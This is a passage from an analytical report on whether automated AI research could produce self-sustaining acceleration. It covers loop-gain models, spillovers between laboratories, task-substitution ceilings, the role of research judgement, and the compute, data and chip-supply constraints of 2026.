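| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |

Rising closure takes R above one at about x = 0.11, and hardening brings it back below one at about x = 0.30. Burtsev puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level competence, at x = 0.5, so in this example the self-amplifying period ends before AGI arrives. The period still helps shorten the time to AGI from 24 years without feedback to about 13.

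Feedback can bring AGI forward even if R never reaches one. With a = 0.5, R stays below 0.2, yet AGI arrives nearly three years earlier than without feedback. All of these dates depend on numbers that Burtsev chose for illustration, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly.

A new approach to AI could restart the process by raising the limit. If a discovery at x = 0.5 raised the limit from 1 to 1.5, the remaining distance would double, σ would halve, and R would rise from 0.74 to about 1.5.

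Cunningham and colleagues describe another way acceleration can stop, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose that training has two stages, each taking half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that stage's computing needs to zero, total efficiency would only double. The feedback would look strong while the improvable stage used much of the computing power, then fade as its share shrank. Some components also have little room for improvement. If a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, optimisation can at most double that.

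### Spillovers between laboratories

Laboratories learn from one another through publications, shared software, new hires and access to one another's models. An improvement at one laboratory can therefore lead to improvements at another that in turn help the first. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this kind of feedback among sectors of research, along with a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model when the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of elasticities exceeds one.

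Burtsev applies the same mathematics to laboratories. The entry in row i and column j of his matrix is the gain that laboratory i gets from an improvement at laboratory j, divided by the hardening that i faces. Take two laboratories that each have an internal gain of 0.7 and a cross-gain of 0.4:

| | From laboratory 1 | From laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To laboratory 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To laboratory 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

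Each is below the threshold alone. If both improve by one unit, each gets back 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.1 and the pair is above the threshold.

Suppose only laboratory 1 improves by one unit. After one round, its improvement is 0.7 and laboratory 2's is 0.4. The two improvements are 0.65 and 0.56 after two rounds, and 0.68 and 0.65 after three. Their total grows by 10 per cent each round, from 1 to 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33. Someone who measured only laboratory 1 would see its improvement shrink for two rounds before it grew. Laboratory 1's lead over laboratory 2 shrinks by 70 per cent each round, because the matrix's other eigenvalue is 0.3.

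Spillovers between laboratories strengthen the loop only if they run in both directions. For two laboratories with the same internal gain, the largest eigenvalue is that gain plus the geometric mean of the two cross-gains. With an internal gain of 0.7, unequal cross-gains of 0.8 and 0.2 still give 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. But if laboratory 2 learns from laboratory 1 and gives nothing back, the geometric mean is zero and the largest eigenvalue stays at 0.7, however much laboratory 2 learns. So when rivals copy a leading company, its loop gets stronger only if some of their improvements return to it.

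In one of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories are each below the threshold but exchange improvements freely, and they take about 2.8 years to get from AGI to what he calls superintelligence, a much higher level. In another, the leader starts exactly at the threshold on its own but exchanges little with its rivals, and the same step takes 6.1 years. The open group is faster even though its baseline research effort is 20 per cent lower. The link strengths are again invented, so the comparison shows that openness can outweigh effort but doesn't establish that it does among real companies.

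The loop gain of 0.56 from the earlier calibration already reflects ideas that companies took from one another, because the estimate uses algorithmic progress across the industry. Adding a cross-gain of 0.4 would count those ideas twice.

The same mathematics applies to separate lines of research inside one company. Cunningham and colleagues consider one line that makes training more efficient and another that makes finished models cheaper to run. Cheaper models mean more AI workers for both lines, and this extra loop could push a company over the threshold even if the training loop alone would not. Early evidence suggests that the extra loop is weak. In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while further spending on human labour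 kept producing gains.

### Full automation and acceleration

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation, which is close to the closure threshold. This definition does not specify whether each successor would arrive sooner than the last or be a bigger improvement.

Eth and Davidson examine what happens after full automation if computing hardware stays fixed. They measure software by its effect on research, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of automated researchers. Research effort therefore doubles whenever software does, so the loop gain is r, the return to research.

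If r = 0.7, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, for software to improve twofold. Each doubling therefore takes 2.7 times as much work as the one before, but the automated workforce is twice as productive, so the work takes about 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months even though progress was slowing. If r = 3, each doubling would take only 63 per cent as long as the last, so the second would take 19 days and the third 12.

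Full automation is therefore not sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration, although it could bring a year of very fast progress. Eth and Davidson think r is probably above one, and most of the estimates they report support this. But those estimates come from research done by people and mainly concern the efficiency of training models, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the efficiency of running them. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, which gives more weight to the efficiency of running models, is too close to one to establish whether r is above one.

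Closure could still push research over the growth threshold. With a return of 1.07 and the reported fourfold uplift, the loop gain is 0.60 while people do part of the work. Under Eth and Davidson's assumptions, full automation would raise it to 1.07, because research effort would then rise in step with software. The increase would be smaller if experiments ran short of computing power, a possibility those assumptions leave out.

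Full automation may not be necessary either. With the return of 1.89 for language models, the same fourfold uplift gives a loop gain of 1.06 in a company that still depends on its researchers. In Tadepalli's model, some research tasks always remain for people, so the loop never closes. Progress can still keep accelerating with fixed staff and compute if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough and the compute needed to run it falls fast enough.

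## How much the remaining human tasks matter

A research loop that needs people for one of its five steps fails the RAF test, and so does one that needs them for all five. In practice people usually stay involved, and the two loops can then run at very different speeds. The difference depends on how much plentiful automated work can make up for scarce human work.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives a first estimate. The time a job takes is the sum of the times of its parts, so speeding up one part can save only the time that part used to take. Suppose each step of the five-step loop takes one day, so a full round takes five. If AI does four of the steps ten times as fast, those four take 0.4 days in total and the human judge still takes one day. The round then takes 1.4 days, so the loop runs about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did the four steps instantly, the round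 would still take one day, and the loop would run 5 times as fast.

By then the judge's step matters more than the other four. With those four running at ten times their old speed, halving the judging time would cut the round to 0.9 days, making it 5.6 times as fast as it was originally. Making the four automated steps instantaneous would shorten the round by less.

Benjamin Jones notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that the law combines the speeds of the parts in a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the slowest parts. If four parts run at speed 10 and one runs at speed 1, their ordinary average is 8.2 but their harmonic mean is 3.6.

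The law assumes that every round needs a fixed amount of each step, but a real laboratory has some choice in how much of each it uses. It could run an experiment more carefully so that the result is easier to judge, or try several ideas when it can't tell which is best.

### Ceilings on research output

Economists model such trade-offs by assuming that output comes from many complementary tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a "weak link" structure, because the tasks in shortest supply limit the total. In their model, automating a task spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates people on fewer. When machines are plentiful and people are scarce, the gain from concentrating people outweighs the loss from spreading machines. But as machines improve, the tasks that people still do account for a growing share of costs and increasingly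 limit growth. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed it in slow-growing service industries. Aghion and colleagues show that it can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the work of finding new ideas.

Tadepalli applies this kind of model to AI research. The share of tasks that AI can do is α. The ease of substitution between tasks is σ, which is zero if the laboratory needs all tasks in fixed proportions and rises towards one as substitution gets easier. If r is the amount of work done on each task, research output is

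R = [average of r^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1))

To find the most that research could produce at a given α, suppose that AI can do unlimited work on its own tasks. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for those tasks shrink to zero. All the staff now work on the remaining share, 1 − α, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−α) times as much labour as it did when people did everything. The average is therefore (1−α) × (1/(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ), and raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

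ceiling = (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

This is a multiple of what the same staff would produce without AI. The table gives some values.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

With 80 per cent of tasks automated, the ceiling is 5 if σ = 0, the same as under Amdahl's law, and about 62 if σ = 0.61. In both cases, moving all staff to the remaining fifth of the tasks gives each of those tasks five times as much labour. That is the entire gain when σ = 0, because an experiment is worthless until someone judges it. When σ = 0.61, the abundant automated work multiplies output by about another 12.

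Both figures also assume that people can switch tasks. If the judges already worked full time and the engineers could not judge results, the fivefold gain from moving the engineers would disappear. The ceiling would fall to about 12 for σ = 0.61. For σ = 0 it would fall to 1, so automating four-fifths of the work would not speed up research.

Tadepalli takes σ = 0.61 from a model of the whole economy and treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. Over that range, the ceiling for 80 per cent automation runs from 5 to almost 13,000, so the formula is not very informative about AI research until somebody measures σ there.

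The best evidence from research itself suggests that σ is near 0.5. Benjamin Jones reports that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that collaborators' contributions were complements in every field, with a median equivalent to σ = 0.5. But substitution between people and machines may be harder or easier than substitution between people. Jones also offers an informal test, which is to ask what happened when machines became vastly better at an important research task. His computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

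With σ = 0.5, and machines already accounting for a third of research spending, Jones calculates that infinitely capable machines could speed up research at most 4 times if they took over a quarter of the tasks people do now. If they took over 90 per cent, the limit would be 225 times. A tenfold speed-up is impossible unless machines take over more than about half of these tasks. If they took over 80 per cent, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. At this stage, widening the range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than making it much better at a few.

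### Two conditions for acceleration

The ceilings assume unlimited AI work, but a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of copies of a model. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula for research output with σ = 0.61 and measures AI work in units of what the human staff can do.

| AI work available | AI can do 80% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the staff's | 9.9 | 11 |
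| 100 times the staff's | 33 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 62 | 370 |

With one unit of human work and ten of AI work, extending AI from 80 to 90 per cent of the tasks barely raises output, because the same AI work has to cover more tasks. Output can never exceed the sum of human and AI work, here 11. With unlimited AI work, the same extension raises output sixfold.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two things in Tadepalli's model. AI must become more efficient fast enough, so that a fixed stock of chips supplies more and more work, and the share of tasks left to people must shrink fast enough to keep raising the ceiling. The efficiency return is the number of times AI work doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far, and the capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles. Both must exceed one, because a shortfall in either eventually holds back the whole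 process, however high the other is.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the capability return from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model has a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, which the calculation holds fixed. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people.

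Together these figures imply that doubling cumulative research cuts the human share of tasks by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold. That is a capability return of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return from the previous section is only 1.07.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. Progress accelerated in 49 per cent of them, because both conditions held. Only the capability condition held in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges chosen. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is firmer, since the efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

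Progress accelerates in about half of these simulations, although the loop never closes in any of them. If the human share falls by a factor of 2.5 with each doubling of research, five doublings reduce it to about a hundredth of its starting value, but it never reaches zero. The whole staff works on the shrinking set of human tasks, so the ceiling those tasks impose rises without limit.

The capability estimate is weaker than its high value suggests because it measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Deciding which research direction deserves a large training run may take an experienced scientist ten minutes, so the estimate would rank it among the easiest tasks on the list. Toner and colleagues also point out that tests of AI contain very few "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, a lot of context or results that are hard to measure. If AI learns these tasks more slowly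 than others, the human share will shrink more slowly than METR's list implies.

The model also leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli names as one of the largest potential obstacles to acceleration. In the model, chips only run AI workers, which never have to wait for an experiment. The estimate could instead be too low if AI became much better than the best people at choosing research directions, because the model would include only a gain in efficiency on that task.

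### Growth spurts and narrow progress

A similar bottleneck can arise in the training process, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In the earlier example, AI can improve only one of two stages that each use half of the computing power. The loop gain for that stage is proportional to its share of the computing power, since a stage that uses little of it has little effect on the final model. If the gain starts at 1.2, it falls to one once AI has made the stage 40 per cent more efficient, because the stage's share has then fallen from 50 to 42 per cent. At that point, training as a whole is only 17 per cent more efficient. Further improvements still help, but progress on that stage no longer speeds itself up.

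Cunningham and colleagues consider such spurts likely, because AI will probably help most where changes are easy to test. A laboratory can quickly test whether a change makes a model cheaper to run, but testing a new model design may take a large training run. A spurt could continue if AI learned to ease the next bottleneck before the first gains ran out.

Progress can also be uneven between narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Suppose the feedback loops for algorithmic efficiency add up to 1.1, so efficiency accelerates, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes further gains 0.2 per cent less effective at raising broad capabilities. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so their progress slows even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

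This matters for research too, because some research tasks may depend on broad capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could get very good at raising benchmark scores while remaining weak at what they call "vision" or "taste". The loop would then accelerate progress only in the work that AI already does well. They add that a narrow system might still lead to broad progress by discovering something generally useful, such as an algorithm that learns from very few examples.

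### The apple-picking model

All the models so far measure algorithmic progress by its total amount, whether it came from a deep idea or from many small adjustments. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead treats discoveries as apples at different heights on a tree. People can reach all of them, while AI picks quickly and cheaply but only up to a certain height.

Suppose people have picked 50 of a tree's 100 apples, the other 50 are spread evenly from top to bottom, and AI can reach the lowest 40 per cent of the tree. AI can then pick at most 20 more apples. Running twice as many copies of the model would pick those 20 sooner but would not reach the other 30. If people pick a tenth of the remaining apples each year, they would need about five years to get from 50 to 30 without AI. AI saves them those five years once. After that, they again pick a tenth of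 what remains each year.

Under Amdahl's law, automating a step speeds up every later round of research. In the apple-picking model, a new generation of AI instead produces a jump in progress, which then returns to the human pace until a more capable AI produces another jump. If companies release new AI models often enough, the jumps may look like steady acceleration, but they would stop if the AI models stopped improving.

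Evidence from early 2026 fits this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, mostly adjustments to existing settings. Together, these cut the training time by about 11 per cent. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, the two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1 per cent each, whereas a new training method devised by people had saved 21 per cent. These examples show what the models of that time could achieve, and later models may achieve much more.

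The model leaves out the help that AI gives to human researchers, who may find the high apples faster with better tools. Tadepalli objects that it treats AI work as abundant and so omits the cost of running AI systems.

Cunningham and Shetty also describe a version in which the AI picker grows taller as people and AI harvest more apples. Progress then sustains itself if apples are dense enough just above the AI's current reach. Suppose each apple picked lets the next model reach 0.8 new ones. Ten new apples then lead to 8 more, then 6.4, and the total levels off at about 50. If each apple led to 1.2 new ones instead, the harvest would keep growing.

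The number of possible discoveries can vary with difficulty, so a self-sustaining loop of automated research could stall at a level of difficulty where there are few to make. Human researchers could get it past such a gap, because the harder discoveries they make also make the next model more capable. They might then matter a great deal for a short time and very little afterwards.

### Can one human task block the loop?

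Research judgement, often called research taste, is the task most often said to be beyond AI. It includes choosing which questions to pursue, which results to believe and when to give up. In the Jones model of the previous section, more researchers can always make up for weaker judgement. Tadepalli points out that this model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe, so judgement probably limits what a large number of weaker researchers can do.

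Charles Jones, who devised the 1995 growth model, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers calculate at enormous speed but people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. He expects large gains only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. New human tasks may also appear as old ones disappear, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model. Benjamin Jones cites a precedent from the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observed that computers transformed key parts of particle physics while people went on doing a large share of the important work. If new human tasks appeared as fast as AI took over old ones, α and the ceiling would both stop rising.

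If the number of human researchers stayed fixed, a task that AI could never do and nothing else could replace would eventually end any acceleration, because research output would reach a ceiling while new ideas kept getting harder to find. But even if 5 per cent of the work stayed with people for ever, research could speed up 20-fold with σ = 0, and about 2,200-fold with σ = 0.61, before reaching that ceiling.

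There is also some evidence that AI can exercise research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of AI research decisions made by its models and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people half of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. They also cite one study that rated AI-generated research ideas highly against human ones, and another that found AI weak in both taste and execution. None of these results tests whether AI can choose a research programme that proves worthwhile after two years, which is different from making better individual decisions. But they suggest that AI is acquiring judgement gradually, which fits Tadepalli's shrinking human share better than a fixed barrier.

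*You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that a researcher's judgement, or "taste", helps them choose informative experiments, and the results improve that judgement. If this is right, more thinking alone will not give AI good judgement. But AI that runs many experiments and learns from them could acquire it as people do, and perhaps faster.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that in the US economy, machines' productivity at given tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. This suggests that each part of judgement AI takes over would probably keep improving faster than it did when people were responsible for it.

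New evidence may not settle the argument soon, because each side can account for a long run of results that seem to favour the other. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress tend to blame an apparent bottleneck on poor tools that somebody will soon fix. People who expect slow progress reply that AI has automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so its success with them is weak evidence about how it will do on the rest.

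Judgement seems more likely to slow the loop than to block it, because a laboratory can make up for a shortage of it in two ways. AI can get better at judging, or the laboratory can test more ideas and rely less on choosing well. But a laboratory that tests ten ideas because it cannot pick the best one needs roughly ten times as much computing power for experiments.

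## Inputs the loop cannot make for itself

A laboratory that makes up for weak judgement by testing more ideas needs more computing power, and software cannot manufacture chips. Chips belong to the food set, along with electricity, much of the data, and permission to build data centres. The RAF test checks only whether each of these is available, not which of them limits the speed of the loop. Biochemists have long faced the same problem with enzymes, and they have concluded that control over the rate of a process is usually shared among several enzymes.

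### How steps share control

The review *The return of metabolism* rejects the common textbook claim that three enzymes are the rate-limiting steps of glycolysis, the pathway by which cells break down sugar. Three steps cannot all be purely rate-limiting, because speeding up a purely rate-limiting step by 1 per cent would speed up the whole pathway by 1 per cent, and speeding up any other step would have no effect.

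Metabolic control analysis, which several groups developed independently around 1973, instead gives every step a number called its flux control coefficient. This is the percentage change in the pathway's flow when the amount of that step's enzyme rises by 1 per cent, so it is an elasticity. For any one flow, the coefficients of all the steps add up to one, because raising every enzyme by 1 per cent speeds up every reaction, and therefore the flow, by 1 per cent, and this total effect is the sum of the separate effects. *Structural Control of Metabolic Flux* therefore describes the coefficients as a measure of each step's "share of control".

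Many shares are tiny. Sauro (2024), in *50 Years of metabolic control analysis*, recalls that Henrik Kacser, one of the field's founders, took up the subject after seeing that the mould *Neurospora* could lose 95 per cent of an enzyme and look virtually unchanged. In a chain where each step adds its own delay, a step that causes a thousandth of the total delay can become 20 times slower and reduce the flow by only about 2 per cent.

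A share can also be negative if a step diverts material from the flow of interest. Serving customers has this effect on AI research, because it uses chips that could run experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and serving its products in 2025.

### Shares of control and shares of spending

Suppose a round of research consists of running experiments and thinking, where thinking covers everything else. With budgets measured in millions of dollars, experiments take 900 days divided by their budget, and thinking takes 400 days divided by its budget. The laboratory has $100 million.

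| Experiments | Thinking | Length of a round | Experiments' share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $50m | 18 + 8 = 26 days | 69% |
| $60m | $40m | 15 + 10 = 25 days | 60% |
| $70m | $30m | 12.9 + 13.3 = 26.2 days | 49% |

A part's share of the time is also its share of control over the round's speed. The round is fastest when experiments take 60 per cent of both the time and the money. When the budget is split evenly, experiments have 69 per cent of the control but only half of the money, so the laboratory can speed up the round by moving money to them.

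Noor and Liebermeister (2024) describe the same rule for cells in *Optimal enzyme profiles in unbranched metabolic pathways*. When a cell gets the largest possible flow from a fixed amount of enzyme, each enzyme's control coefficient equals its share of the total. Cunningham and colleagues prove the economic version. If a laboratory minimises its costs, and doubling every input doubles its research effort, the elasticity of effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of spending. In both cases, the last unit of enzyme or money must produce the same improvement wherever it is used, since otherwise moving it would help.

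By this rule, each input's share of spending shows how much control it has over output, so no experiments need to be observed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing power made up most of AI companies' expenses by early 2026. The rule therefore implies that computing power has more control over their output than any other input, although those expenses include the cost of serving customers.

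The rule assumes that a company can buy as much of an input as it wants at the going price. If suppliers ration chips, an extra chip is worth more to the company than its price, so the share of spending that goes to chips understates how much they matter. Spending also understates the importance of permission to build, which costs very little even though a data centre can't produce anything without it.

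The rule also holds only for small changes. If AI made thinking ten times as fast in the best case above, a round would take 16 days instead of 25. Experiments would then have 94 per cent of the control, and making thinking instantaneous would save only one more day.

### Experimental compute

The example assumes that thinking cannot replace experiments. In practice it can to some extent, because a researcher who designs experiments carefully needs fewer of them. Others reply that ideas must eventually be tested in a large, expensive experiment. The disagreement is about σ, which here measures how easily computing power and cognitive work can substitute for each other. They are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one. The example uses σ = 0.5.

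Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They assembled 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for research. Their method assumes that laboratories minimise costs. Under that assumption, when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ per cent, so the slope of that relationship is an estimate of σ.

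The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58 with one way of counting compute and −0.10 with another. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So, depending on how compute is counted, the same records imply either that researchers can easily replace compute or that they cannot replace it at all.

The first estimate uses raw computing power. The second uses the number of experiments the laboratory could run at the size of a leading model, on the view that a large model needs large tests. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and leading models need four times as much compute to train. A laboratory responds by buying four times as much research compute per employee. Raw compute per employee has quadrupled after its price halved, which implies σ is 2. But a full-sized experiment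 now costs twice as much, and the laboratory can run the same number per employee as before, so the second measure implies σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu point out a sign that the first version is wrong. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the leading models to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The second version also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-sized experiments constant at every company and in every year, so an estimate of how companies adjust that number cannot be worth much.

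Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio from Epoch AI, which estimates that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, leaving about 90 per cent for experiments. Epoch AI counts any training that did not directly affect a released model as experimental, which explains at least part of the difference. The level of the ratio does not affect either estimate of σ, because a constant factor cancels out, but a change in the ratio over the decade would bias both.

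The value of σ determines how much a laboratory with fixed computing power can gain from abundant AI labour. The next table starts from the example's 60/40 division of control and multiplies only cognitive work.

| σ | 10 times the cognitive work | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 99 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 3.7 | 26 | no limit |

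The entries show how many times faster research effort becomes. Every row has the same elasticity at the start, so we cannot tell from today's spending shares which row applies. The limit also rises steeply as σ approaches one, so even if compute and labour are complements, compute may not stop progress soon.

Whitfill and Wu work out when progress accelerates on fixed hardware once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above one, it accelerates when the return to research exceeds one, as in Eth and Davidson's model. If σ is exactly one, the return multiplied by labour's share must exceed one, so with a 40 per cent share the return must exceed 2.5. If σ is below one, progress accelerates indefinitely only if each discovery makes the next one easier, which they consider fairly implausible.

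In their model, better algorithms increase the effective computing power of the experiments and of the leading training run by the same factor, so the laboratory still can't run any more full-sized experiments. Learning more from small tests would help. If AI could predict a large model's behaviour from tests a thousandth of its size, where people need tests a hundredth of its size, the laboratory could run ten times as many useful experiments.

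A shortage of experiments would also weaken the loop in Burtsev's model. He notes that experimental capacity can become a bottleneck as throughput rises, which lowers the fraction of a potential gain that reaches a successor model. If a laboratory can test 100 ideas a week and its AI proposes 400, the extra ideas help only by letting it choose a better 100 to test.

An experiment could narrow down σ far better than old accounts can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They admit that this is expensive, and propose asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

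### Training compute and the origin of algorithmic gains

Computing power may also limit the loop by limiting how much better algorithms help. A widely cited estimate is that algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this total by removing the innovations of that period from a small modern model. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements gave a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains. Even with published estimates for innovations they could not test, the total stayed below 100.

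They concluded that most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. They trained two designs at a range of sizes: the transformer, which is the basis of today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and training data also produced a gain that grows with scale. Together, the switch to transformers and this better balance account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

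This matters because self-sustaining acceleration has to work without growth in training compute. If past algorithms made training more efficient mainly because compute budgets kept growing, past progress overstates what a laboratory with a fixed compute budget could achieve. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Using the slower rate would lower the return to research in their calibration from 1 to about 0.4. That figure is probably too pessimistic for a leading company, which would keep the scale it already has.

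It also makes small experiments less informative. An innovation that helps only large models shows little benefit in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some good ideas make small models worse. A laboratory that lacks the compute to use such ideas might therefore also fail to discover them.

The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Its largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The factor of 350 also depends heavily on the exact slopes of the two curves. The study's full reconstruction reaches a 3,360-fold gain, which leaves a further factor of 6.5 unexplained.

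Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic gains have favoured large scale, but suggest this is because companies expected their computing power to grow and so looked for methods that would work well with more of it. If budgets had been fixed, researchers might have found methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups with few chips already try to do. AI improving itself on fixed hardware would also have reason to look for such methods.

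Some evidence supports this objection. The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 happened at a small scale by today's standards. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs did not contribute to the fall. Better training data may explain part of it, but Gundlach and colleagues did not test that experimentally. The fall still suggests that progress toward a fixed, modest target can be fast when people work on it deliberately. The historical pattern is a reason to expect slower progress on fixed compute, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much slower.

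### Data

Researchers disagree about the role of data even in past AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and large purchases of material for later stages of training. If so, AI that only rewrites training code addresses the smaller part of the problem. They also cite the opposing argument that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, so data need not become a bottleneck.

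Measurements of data quality do not settle this. Gundlach and colleagues report that one recent dataset is claimed to give a tenfold gain in training efficiency, while most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another. They consider even the threefold figure highly uncertain, because a model's error on one dataset is hard to compare with its error on another.

The loop also depends on outside sources more for some kinds of data than for others. Filtering web text looks like a one-time gain, since a company can discard the bad pages only once. Practice tasks that a computer can grade are closer to a product of the loop, because models can write more of them. In the RAF test, these tasks leave the food set once a model makes them, while records of how people do work without checkable answers stay in it. Limits on data are therefore more likely to narrow AI progress than to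 stop it.

### Supply in late 2026

Until the end of 2025, the leading companies bought far more chips each year, so they did not have to work with a fixed supply. Epoch AI used OpenAI's published power use to estimate the company's computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| End of year | Power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100s |
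| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100s |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million H100s |

Capacity grew 17-fold in two years, while power use grew between nine- and tenfold because newer chips do more work per watt.

The world's supply is growing more slowly than that. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but does not find them statistically significant and suggests they may reflect a pause between chip generations. A company can outgrow the market only by taking a larger share of it. If a company started with a fifth of all capacity and quadrupled its own each year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would need every AI chip in the world after about three and a half years.

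The supply of AI chips depends on fast memory as well as chip factories, and by late 2026 demand from AI data centres had made memory scarce. Higher prices should eventually lead to more memory factories, but until then a company that spends more mostly gets memory that would have gone to other buyers.

Electricity supply has so far kept up with AI's large demands. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the AI chips it tracks would together draw more than 10 GW, about twice the average consumption of New York City, excluding cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This growth is evidence against a hard limit on power up to 2026, but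 only weak evidence about whether sites several times as large could get enough power.

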